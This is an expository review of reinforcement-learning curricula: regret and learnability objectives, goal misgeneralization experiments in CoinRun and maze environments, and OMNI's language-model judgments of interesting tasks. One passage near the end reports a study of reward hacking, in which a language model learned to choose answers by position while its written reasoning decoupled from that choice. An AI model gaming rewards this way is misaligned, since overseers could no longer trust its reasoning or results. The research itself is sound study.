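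SFL needs tasks with a clear success or failure, and many extra attempts to measure p. Its formula also has a preference built in, because p(1 − p) is highest at a success rate of one half, whatever the task or stage of learning. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) divides the field's objectives into regret-based and success-based ones, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted learnability because of these findings.

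Rutherford and colleagues also changed the testing method, because they regard hand-designed test mazes as arbitrary. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, found the ones on which each agent did worst, and reran the agent on those so that bad luck in the first round wouldn't count. In the standard maze environment, most methods scored similarly on the hand-designed levels, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst-case ones. The new test still depends on human choices, because people write the generator that produces the levels. A labyrinth would almost never appear among 10,000 random levels, so a high score doesn't show that an agent could solve one.

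### High regret with nothing left to learn

Maximising regret can stop an agent from learning, even when regret is measured exactly. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent, with the goal on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. An agent that guesses averages 0, while one that knew the answer would receive 1, so the guessing agent's regret is 1.0 and training cannot lower it. The level space also contains ordinary mazes with a reward of 0.9, on which regret can never exceed 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will end up presenting only the two T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the others.

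The outcome depends on the reward scale. If the T-mazes gave rewards of 0.5 and −0.5, guessing would have a regret of 0.5, and the adversary would concentrate on the ordinary mazes until the agent's regret on them fell to 0.5.

Beukman and colleagues proposed ReMiDi, an algorithm that plays the regret game repeatedly. After the first game, it fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the T-mazes, removes those levels and starts a new game on the rest. They proved that the original guarantee still holds and that the largest regret on the remaining levels never increases. The full procedure would continue until an adversary had sampled every level, which is infeasible in practice. They present ReMiDi as a proof of concept.

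Learnability also has this problem. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, so both mazes get the maximum score of 0.25. SFL is less likely to stall completely, because half of each batch is random and many other levels can score as highly. But its formula gives the same score to a level the agent is halfway to mastering and one where success is a matter of 50/50 chance.

### Better estimates in 2026

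Mead and colleagues argue that PVL favours the wrong levels because it rewards those where the agent did better than it had predicted, whereas agents usually do worse than predicted on difficult levels. Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), compares the highest value the agent predicted during an attempt with what it went on to achieve. If its prediction rises to 0.7 as it approaches the goal, but it then wanders off and ends with 0.1, MNA counts the difference of 0.6 as regret. Because an agent can be overoptimistic about an impossible level, MNA gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent.

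They combined MNA with DEGen, a trained level builder that fills in cells only when the agent first sees them. The builder gets feedback throughout the attempt and wastes no effort on corners that the agent never visits. They tested the methods in standard mazes and in mazes with a key and a locked door. In most random levels of the second kind the agent can ignore the key, but people adapted the test mazes so that it had to open the door. The average success rates were:

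| Method | Standard mazes | Key mazes | Key mazes, larger training levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 76% | 52% | – |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | – |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | – |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 43% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 80% |

In the key mazes, PLR with the older estimate did much worse than no selection, so a poor objective can be worse than none. In the last column, the training levels grew from 13 by 13 cells to 21 by 21. Larger random levels rarely require the key, so the replay methods have little to select from.

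MNA isn't better everywhere. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares, ACCEL with MaxMC did best, and SFL never solved 18 of the 20 test levels. Most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard, so a score that favours difficulty may be less useful there. DEGen also took about 26 hours to train in the standard mazes, compared with 7 for PLR, a difference that doesn't show up when methods are compared by number of updates.

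DEGen's builder also reflects human preferences. During training, a penalty pushes it towards a fixed mix of 48.5% walls, 48.5% empty cells and 1% each of goals, keys and doors. Mead and colleagues added the penalty because the general remedy for repetitive levels, which encourages the builder to use all options equally, would make keys and doors as likely as walls.

A different reply abandons the estimate of regret. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, score a level by how much one provisional round of training on it changes the agent's network:

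S = (1/α) × ‖θ_new − θ_old‖²

where θ here stands for the network's parameters and α for the size of the training step. If the update follows the exact direction of improvement, this number approximates the gain in performance on that level. On maze tests the method scored 0.964, averaged over the middle half of the results, against 0.808 for the best competitor. Real updates contain noise, however, and a large change needn't be an improvement. In a T-maze, a lucky guess could push the agent to the left and the next one back to the right, and both levels might keep scoring well.

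### Does the gain come from an easy start?

ACCEL's success had left open whether the editing or the empty rooms deserved the credit. Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, separated the two with 14 curricula and five simulated four-legged robots. Eight numbers describe each terrain, including its slope, stair height and gap width. A difficulty d between 0 and 1 moves all eight towards flat ground:

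θ_d = θ_flat + d × (θ − θ_flat)

Ordinary domain randomization used terrain at full strength. A control called DR-easy also drew its terrain at random, but at a tenth of full strength, the same base distribution that ACCEL started from. ACCEL then edited two of the eight numbers at a time, by at most 0.1. Success rates for two of the robots, first on random terrain at a quarter of full strength and then on structured terrain absent from training, were:

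| Method | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| DR-easy | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| PLR | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |
| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |

On random terrain, making the levels easier, without any selection, brought a larger gain than either ACCEL or PLR did. The test explains part of this, since quarter-strength terrain is closer to the easy training levels than to the full-strength ones. On structured terrain, the easy start helped less, and ACCEL was clearly ahead of DR-easy. Selection and editing therefore seem to matter most when the agent faces something unfamiliar.

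Human choices also contribute to the weakness of ordinary domain randomization. Gilewicz and colleagues chose the terrain ranges to suit a robot called W01-TEK, so that random levels would be neither trivial nor mostly impossible for it. On quarter-strength terrain, domain randomization gave W01-TEK a success rate of 84.5%, not far below the best method's 91.2%. The other four robots used the same ranges, scaled to their size. At full strength, the best method solved 19% of levels with Go1 and no more than 5% with the other three.

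Gilewicz and colleagues also listed the methods that were statistically indistinguishable from the best for each robot on each of four kinds of test. The terrain curriculum, which engineers of legged robots had developed by hand, appeared in 13 of the 20 lists, ACCEL in 11, PAIRED in one and domain randomization at full strength in none. The curriculum makes a terrain harder when at least half of the attempts on it succeed, and easier when the robots cover less than half the distance they should. PAIRED had been designed to avoid manual thresholds of this kind.

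## Testing whether a designer's choice becomes the agent's goal

To test whether an agent has learned to look for a goal object or only to head for its usual place, researchers have to move the object, because either strategy can succeed on levels from the usual generator. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports this test in modified Procgen games, where agents often went to the usual place and ignored the object. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training.

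### CoinRun with a movable coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the far right, then tested them with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They had learned to get through new levels by training on varied terrain, but because the coin was always at the far right, they could reach it without learning to look for it.

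When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it far less often, and raising that share reduced misses further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and found that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of the level also collected coins in the rest of it. Both changes are easy to make, but a designer has to suspect beforehand that the coin's position matters.

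Different parts of the same agent also learned different things from training with the fixed coin. Langosco and colleagues used PPO, an algorithm that trains an actor to choose moves and a critic to predict future reward. The critic predicted the most reward next to the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall. So even a designer who knows that the coin is fixed can't predict which of the features that accompany the coin an agent will pursue.

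### Scores for an agent that ignores the coin

An agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway, so a raw score can mislead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin at random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple policy that picked at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The difference of 3.63 percentage points may come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. On one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it.

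Making the coin invisible gives a better comparison, because the agent keeps its skill at staying alive but can't see the coin. Shah and colleagues found that their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline, and their agents missed the visible coin somewhat less often than that baseline would suggest, so they may not have ignored it completely. The scores in the three papers aren't directly comparable, because Armstrong and colleagues used a different baseline from Langosco and colleagues.

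A low score can also mean that the agent is lost. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether a path is more likely to come from an agent pursuing some goal or from a device that reacts to its surroundings by a fixed rule. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from an agent pursuing a goal. For a path that wandered at random after a change of starting point, the probability was 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so researchers there have to judge by watching the agent.

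### Cheese, colours and keys

Procgen's Maze normally puts the cheese at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues fixed it in the upper right corner during training, and the agent later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner and kept enlarging that region. Performance in fully random mazes improved, but the agent relied on location until the region was quite large. The 20% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

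In another version, the goal during training was a yellow diagonal line at a random position. In the test, the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding cases in which the red line blocked the way to it. Nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered, so either choice is wrong only if the designer intended the other.

Keys and Chests is a maze in which the agent earns reward for opening chests, and opening each one uses up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the test levels had twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. The training ratio of chests to keys, which a designer might regard as a difficulty setting, led the agent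 to treat collecting keys as something like a goal rather than just a means of opening chests.

Shah and colleagues found the same effect with the length of an attempt. Their agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it, and each shield destroyed one monster. The agent trained on attempts of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always around, so shields were worth gathering. In tests of 200 steps, it often destroyed every monster early on but kept gathering shields, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on long attempts. Training on attempts of 100 steps was enough to prevent this.

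Shah and colleagues' example with a partner was unplanned. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and it often had an expert partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe its own negative rewards, and did far worse than random behaviour. The agent's developers had suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

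Researchers built most of these environments to produce the failure, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge for many of their own. The environments therefore show that a fixed feature can become a goal, but not how often this happens. Shah and colleagues suggested measuring what fraction of fixed features cause the failure when they change.

### Distinguishing levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned the question of how much variation is enough into mathematics. They compare the true goal R with a proxy goal R̃, such as reaching the corner. V^R(π; θ) is the return that policy π can expect on level θ under the true goal. They then define two kinds of level:

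- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal: argmax V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V^R(π; θ).
- A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true return: V^R(π; θ) < max V^R(π′; θ) − C.

When the cheese is in the corner, the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese, so the level can't distinguish the two goals. When the cheese is elsewhere and reachable, a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there gets no reward, so training on that level can correct it. If walls seal off the cheese, no policy gets any reward, and the mouse again learns nothing about the goal. A count of levels with "varied cheese positions" can therefore overstate how many are useful.

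Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. Training is never perfect, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume only that it finds some policy within a tolerance ε of the best. Their first theorem concerns domain randomization, which maximises average return over a fixed distribution Λ_train. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy after deployment and satisfies both

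V^R(π; Λ_train) ≥ max V^R(π′; Λ_train) − ε

V^R(π; Λ_deploy) < max V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − βC

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing (α = 0.01) and the tolerance is 2% (ε = 0.02). A policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on the other 99% of levels. It loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most 0.01. This is within the tolerance, so training may stop there. If every level after deployment is distinguishing and C is 0.9, the same policy loses more than 0.9 on average.

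If this policy loses more than 0.9 on every distinguishing level, its average loss in training exceeds 0.9α. With the same numbers, that loss passes the tolerance and the policy becomes unacceptable once the share α reaches about 2.2%. In practice, a builder can't calculate the required share this way because nobody knows the tolerance of a real training run in advance. The theorem also shows only that a bad policy is acceptable, not that training will find it.

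The second theorem concerns minimax regret, in which an adversary picks the distribution of levels with the highest regret for each policy. Write G^R(π; Λ) for the regret of π on a distribution Λ. If

max_Λ G^R(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G^R(π′; Λ) + ε

then, for every deployment distribution over the level space,

V^R(π; Λ_deploy) ≥ max V^R(π′; Λ_deploy) − ε

The proof is short when the agent can see the whole level, because some policy is then optimal on every level and the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy whose maximum regret is within ε of zero has regret of at most ε on any distribution of levels, including the one after deployment. In the example, the adversary would present only distinguishing levels, however rare they were to begin with. The corner-seeking policy has a regret above 0.9 on those levels, far above the tolerance of 0.02.

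The guarantee weakens when the agent can't see everything. The permitted loss grows from ε to ε + g, where g is the unavoidable regret on the adversary's levels minus the unavoidable regret on the deployment levels. In the T-mazes that Beukman and colleagues described, an agent that has to guess has an unavoidable regret of 1, while ordinary mazes have none. This makes g equal to 1, so the guarantee doesn't limit the agent's loss in ordinary mazes, where it can't lose more than 0.9 anyway.

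### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three mazes of 13 by 13 cells, modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They mixed levels from two generators, one that made distinguishing levels and one that made non-distinguishing levels. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as comparisons, and tested every agent on distinguishing levels.

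| Environment | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | cheese in the top left corner | cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | cheese and dish together | cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on the usual levels, but on distinguishing levels they competently pursued the corner, the dish or the keys. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun would therefore have been too little in two of the three environments.

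The dish result also depended on the format of the agent's observations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the position of the cheese in one layer of the input and that of the dish in six, to make the dish more tempting. When each had a single layer, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. The format of the observations can therefore influence the learned goal even when the levels and the reward stay the same.

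Longer training helped a little. At a share of 0.1%, domain randomization gradually stopped producing agents that sought the dish after 200 million steps. At lower shares, domain randomization still did worse after 1.5 billion steps than most of the regret-based methods did after 200 million.

Those methods were Robust PLR, which replays high-regret levels, and ACCEL, which also edits them. Each used one of two regret estimates. The practical one subtracts the agent's current average return from the highest return it has achieved on the level. The other subtracts it from the true maximum return, which a search algorithm computes. In Cheese in the Corner, all four combinations worked when distinguishing levels made up 1% of those generated, while domain randomization failed. ACCEL with the true maximum remained very robust in all three environments at every share above zero. A rough count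 from the published settings suggests that the generator produced only about 16 distinguishing levels in 200 million steps at the lowest of these shares. Once ACCEL had one in its buffer, it could fill the buffer with edited copies.

In Keys and Chests, however, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than domain randomization. As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose an agent could earn 2.9 on a level with few chests, but has never earned more than 1.2 there and now averages 1.0. Its true regret is 1.9, but the estimate is 0.2. On a familiar level with many chests, the agent once earned 2.8 and now averages 2.3, so the estimate is 0.5. The algorithm then prefers the familiar level, and ACCEL compounds the mistake by editing that level to make more like it. The guarantee assumes correct regret, but the estimate is least reliable on unfamiliar levels, where it matters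 most.

Worst-case training, which looks for levels with low returns instead of high regret, didn't help either. In Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels in its buffer were unsolvable under most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the levels the generator usually produces. The agents failed even on ordinary mazes.

A good average could also hide specific failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues placed the cheese in each of 122 positions in one maze and found that some agents had blind spots, positions where they failed despite succeeding elsewhere.

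### When edits can create the missing levels

With no distinguishing levels in the base distribution, replay has nothing to find. ACCEL's success then depends on what its edits can change. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared several versions, each of which made 12 small edits to a level. In Cheese in the Corner, three of them worked as follows:

- One version could add or remove walls and move the mouse, but never the cheese. It could copy a distinguishing level but couldn't create one from a level with the cheese in the corner.
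- Another also repositioned the cheese after every set of edits, but put it back in the corner as often as the original generator did.
- The third moved the cheese to a random position every time.

Only the third version prevented goal misgeneralization when the share of distinguishing levels was 0%, with either estimate of regret. The second did worse than the first when distinguishing levels were rare, because its edits usually destroyed them. At a share of 1%, for example, it returned the cheese to the corner 99% of the time. A single line in the editing code can therefore determine whether agents learn to seek the cheese. ACCEL's original edits sometimes moved the goal, but its designers chose that too.

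Automatic selection can thus correct a base distribution that makes important levels too rare, but it can't add levels that neither the generator nor the edits can produce. The second theorem has the same limit, since it covers every distribution over the level space but no levels outside it. If the level space fixes the cheese in the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner has zero regret on every level, so even a perfect adversary can't find a level where it fails.

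A wrong reward is a separate problem, and selecting levels by regret can make it worse. Suppose the designer wants a mouse to seek cheese but mistakenly rewards it for reaching the corner. A mouse that seeks the cheese then has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so an adversary will pick those levels and train the mouse to stop seeking cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable on distinguishing levels, but note that it may not be, because designers are most likely to get the reward wrong in rare cases. A builder can tell a wrong reward from a wrongly learned goal by checking how much reward the agent earns while it misbehaves. Langosco and colleagues point out that this reward is high if the designer specified it wrongly and low if the agent has learned the wrong goal.

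A person can also supply the missing information after training. Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI to compare training images with images from 50 levels where the coin had moved. The algorithm produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. After a human chose the coin, further training raised the agent's success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%, without any reward information from the new levels. The designer only had to make one choice, but someone still had to provide levels with a moved coin.

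### Extensions in 2026

Many agents train on one kind of task after another, so the order of tasks might also influence their goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested this with 108 agents in generated mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a second object. Brown and Young then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair.

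The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although nothing in training had required them to choose between objects. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores predicted which object it would prefer in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents usually gave shape more weight than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent had preferred the matching colour. A builder therefore can't assume that agents will always favour one or the other.

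Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and the value of an object is the sum of its features' values. In the simplest case, where every feature is equally easy to learn, a stage of training changes the values w by

Δw = φ × (v* − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²

Here φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal object and a 0 for every other feature, and v* is the value at which training has no more effect. Suppose v* is 4 and every feature starts with a value of 0. Training on a red cross raises red and cross to 2 each. A black cross is now worth 2, so training on it adds 1 each to black and cross. The final values are 3 for cross, 2 for red and 1 for black. The agent values a red cross at 5 and a black cross at 4, so it prefers its earlier goal to the one it trained on last.

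The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect. Brown and Young used one kind of network and one training run per agent, and no curriculum had more than two stages.

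Robots provide a close parallel to the fixed coin. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six models that turn camera images and written instructions into the movements of a robot arm. After the researchers swapped the requested object with another, five models closed the gripper almost only where the requested object had been in training. The sixth, π0.5, usually went there too, but reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. When the instruction named a different object, models from the same family as π0.5 went to that object's training place. They had apparently learned to associate each instruction with a place.

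Language models can also learn a position. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) used multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The model learned to choose by position, even though the reward for a correct answer was accurate. The study also measured how often a model's written reasoning supports the correct answer while the model selects the rewarded letter. Shuffling the options would presumably show whether a model had learned the position, as moving the coin did in CoinRun.

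A misleading association can also come from outside the environment. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language model in small grid worlds. The model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, but goal-like objects also influenced it when they served no purpose. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the association came from the model's earlier training, and the grid world's designer couldn't have found it by inspecting the generator.

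## Asking a language model which tasks are interesting: OMNI

Regret and learnability estimate how much an agent could still gain on a level. They can't distinguish a new skill from a trivial variation on an old one, because the agent may have just as much left to learn about the variation. Zhang and colleagues proposed filtering out such variations by using a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. Their method, OMNI (Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness), first favours tasks on which the agent's success rate is changing, then applies the language model.

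### Curiosity formulas and their traps

An early formula for interest rewards an agent for whatever it fails to predict:

r = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖

As the agent's predictions about a place improve, the reward shrinks and the agent moves on. But the reward doesn't shrink if what the agent sees is random. If a screen shows 200 binary digits that change at random, the best prediction is 0.5 for every digit, which is always wrong by 0.5. The reward therefore stays at √(200 × 0.5²), or about 7.07, however long the agent watches. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

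*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) includes a test of this kind on a 30-by-30 grid. Half the cells showed 200 new random digits on every visit, and the other half could be learned. After 35,000 steps, an agent with the prediction-error reward still had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable half, about the same as the error on pure noise, so it had learned almost nothing there. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), a noisy TV in a maze slowed learning drastically, but in long runs agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal consistently.

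The first remedy, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), was to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The error on random digits never falls, so watching the screen no longer brings a reward. But a steady supply of small novelties can still trap an agent. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a reward that would not keep an agent at a screen flicking between a few images, but could keep it forever at one that always shows new images.

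Learning progress has the same weakness when the items are tasks instead of images. An agent that can collect two pieces of wood will soon get better at collecting three, and then four. Each improvement is real and correctly counts as progress, so the agent may still be collecting wood when it could have moved on to coal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for dividing long tasks into parts, lists a general measure of interestingness as an open question.

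### New to whom?

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define open-endedness relative to an observer. The observer watches a system produce a series of artifacts, such as tasks, designs or trained agents, and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its series meets two conditions:

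- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. With its knowledge frozen at any point, the observer can always find something harder to predict further on.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series makes any given later artifact easier to predict.

A noisy TV fails the first condition, because the observer eventually learns that the digits are random and its expected error stops changing. A TV that keeps switching to unrelated kinds of noise fails the second, because past channels don't help predict the next one.

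Hughes and colleagues illustrate the role of the observer with a system that designs aircraft. A student of aerospace engineering finds the designs both new and learnable, but a mouse can't learn anything from them, and a superintelligent alien might find nothing new in them. The observer's limits in time also matter. They count AdA, the agent trained in XLand 2.0, as open-ended for a human observer for about one month of training, after which its new abilities start to level off.

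In this definition, the choice of error measure ℓ reflects what the observer finds interesting, because it determines which features the observer tries to predict. For example, a research student reading a series of papers studies the methods and ignores the fonts. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix ℓ without knowledge of the system, since otherwise the observer could ignore the artifacts and invent its own. Somebody still has to choose the observer and ℓ, so the definition makes human judgement explicit but doesn't replace it. Hughes and colleagues treat people as the most important observers and, citing OMNI, suggest that a language model could stand in for them.

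Someone who reads "collect 1 wood, collect 2 wood, collect 3 wood" can predict the next task and finds nothing new in it, but an agent that receives every task as an unrelated code can't see the pattern.

### How OMNI chooses tasks

OMNI calculates learning progress from regular tests of the agent on every task. It first corrects each success rate for luck:

t_norm = (t_eval − t_random) / (1 − t_random)

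Here t_eval is the agent's success rate and t_random is that of a policy that acts at random. If random actions succeed 20% of the time and the agent succeeds 60% of the time, t_norm is 0.5. OMNI then keeps two running averages. The recent average, p_recent, moves a tenth of the way towards each new t_norm, and the gradual average, p_gradual, moves a tenth of the way towards p_recent. Learning progress is the gap between them after a transformation f:

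LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The transformation stretches differences between low success rates. The difference between 10% and 20% gives a learning progress of 0.19, while the difference between 80% and 90% gives 0.015, about 13 times less. Zhang and colleagues wanted to emphasize tasks with low success rates because they are more likely to be new to the agent. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a falling success rate also counts as learning progress, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.

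The second filter is the model of interestingness, a language model that answers True or False for each task. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3 for their first game, Crafter, and GPT-4 for later experiments. The Crafter prompt describes a player who wants to learn as many different skills as possible, lists the tasks the player does well, and asks which of the other tasks are interesting.

The prompt includes three worked examples. In the first, the player can already collect wood. The answer is False for collecting one, two or three pieces of wood and True for every other task on the list, such as making a stone sword or placing a furnace. The other two examples apply the same rule to a player who can make two iron pickaxes and one who can place three stones.

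A short procedure then divides the whole task list:

1. Take the unsorted task with the highest success rate and call it interesting.
2. Give the language model all the interesting tasks so far, as tasks the agent does well, and ask which unsorted tasks are boring.
3. Set those aside as boring, and repeat until no tasks are left.

Suppose collecting wood has the highest success rate. It enters the interesting set without the language model's judgement, and the model then labels collecting 2 to 10 pieces as uninteresting. The next task to enter might be placing a table. The agent's success rates determine which task from each family enters first, and the language model only rules out tasks based on those already chosen, so it never has to rank collecting coal against placing a table.

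Finally, OMNI multiplies the sampling weight of every boring task by 0.001. The agent can still meet these tasks, but very rarely.

### Fifteen interesting tasks in Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which a player gathers materials and makes tools that give access to further materials. The original has 22 tasks. Zhang and colleagues removed the survival parts, such as finding food and fighting monsters, and declared the remaining 15 tasks interesting.

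Zhang and colleagues then added 90 boring tasks, which repeat the 15 with larger numbers. In 54 of them the agent must collect between 2 and 10 units of one of six resources, and in the other 36 it must make or place between 2 and 5 of one of nine objects. They also added 1,023 tasks to represent challenges far beyond the agent's ability, and recorded every attempt at these as a failure.

Each method trained agents for 100 million steps in ten separate runs. An agent counted as having learned a task if it succeeded at least 20% of the time. The median results were:

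| How tasks were chosen | Tasks learned, of 105 | Interesting tasks learned, of 15 | Average success on the 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

The mix of tasks accounts for much of these gaps. Uniform sampling makes 91% of its attempts on the 1,023 impossible tasks, so its poor result was almost guaranteed. Of the 105 learnable tasks, six in seven are repeats. If all 105 showed equal learning progress, a curriculum based on progress alone would devote 86% of its training on those tasks to the repeats, while OMNI would devote 0.6%. OMNI would have less to remove if the list had fewer repeats.

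In a shorter test with only three runs per method, Zhang and colleagues put the survival elements back. OMNI still did best, so its advantage doesn't depend on leaving them out.

### BabyAI and the hand-written oracle

BabyAI is a grid world in which an agent follows written instructions of four kinds: go to an object, pick one up, open a door, or put one object next to another. Zhang and colleagues allowed sequences of up to five instructions, which makes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,364 tasks. Agents learned one task with uniform sampling, four with learning progress and eight with OMNI. Average success across all tasks stayed below 1% for every method, because most sequences were too hard.

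To check the language model's judgements, Zhang and colleagues built an oracle, a hand-written list of interesting tasks that replaces the language model. In Crafter, the oracle gives the 15 original tasks full weight and all other tasks a weight of 0.001. In BabyAI, it favours the four single instructions. OMNI performed almost as well as the oracle in both games, and only one of the statistical comparisons showed a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues conclude that language models can capture key aspects of what people typically find interesting.

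The BabyAI prompt gives a simpler explanation for the match. In its worked examples, a task is interesting if it contains a kind of action that the agent hasn't mastered, and boring if it only recombines familiar actions. By this rule, even a five-part task can be interesting, whereas the oracle labels all such tasks boring. But the sorting procedure removes this difference, as long as each single instruction is easier than any sequence that includes it. For example, going to an object might enter the interesting set first, and the model would then label every sequence made up only of going to objects boring. Picking something up might enter next. After four rounds, the set contains every kind of action and each remaining task is a recombination, so a model that follows the examples ends up with exactly the oracle's four tasks.

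### Compound tasks and synonyms

Two further experiments in Crafter used other kinds of redundant task and 30 million training steps. The first added every pair of the 15 original tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe, for another 105 boring tasks. The second gave each verb five synonyms, so that "gather wood" and "harvest wood" joined "collect wood" as separate tasks with the same condition for success. The median numbers of tasks learned, including boring ones, were:

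| Added tasks | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 6 | 67 | 96 | 101 |
| Synonyms, original prompt | 80 | 302 | 307 | 389 |
| Synonyms, corrected prompt | 80 | 302 | 393 | 389 |

With the original prompt, OMNI did almost no better than learning progress on the full list of synonyms. GPT-3 rated "gather wood" uninteresting once the agent could collect wood, which would be sensible if the agent understood English. But the agent received each task as a record of which words it contained, and in that format "gather" has nothing in common with "collect", so it had to learn each synonym separately. Zhang and colleagues traced the problem by comparing OMNI with the oracle. They added to the prompt that the agent had no knowledge of language and perceived synonyms as completely different, and OMNI then matched the oracle.

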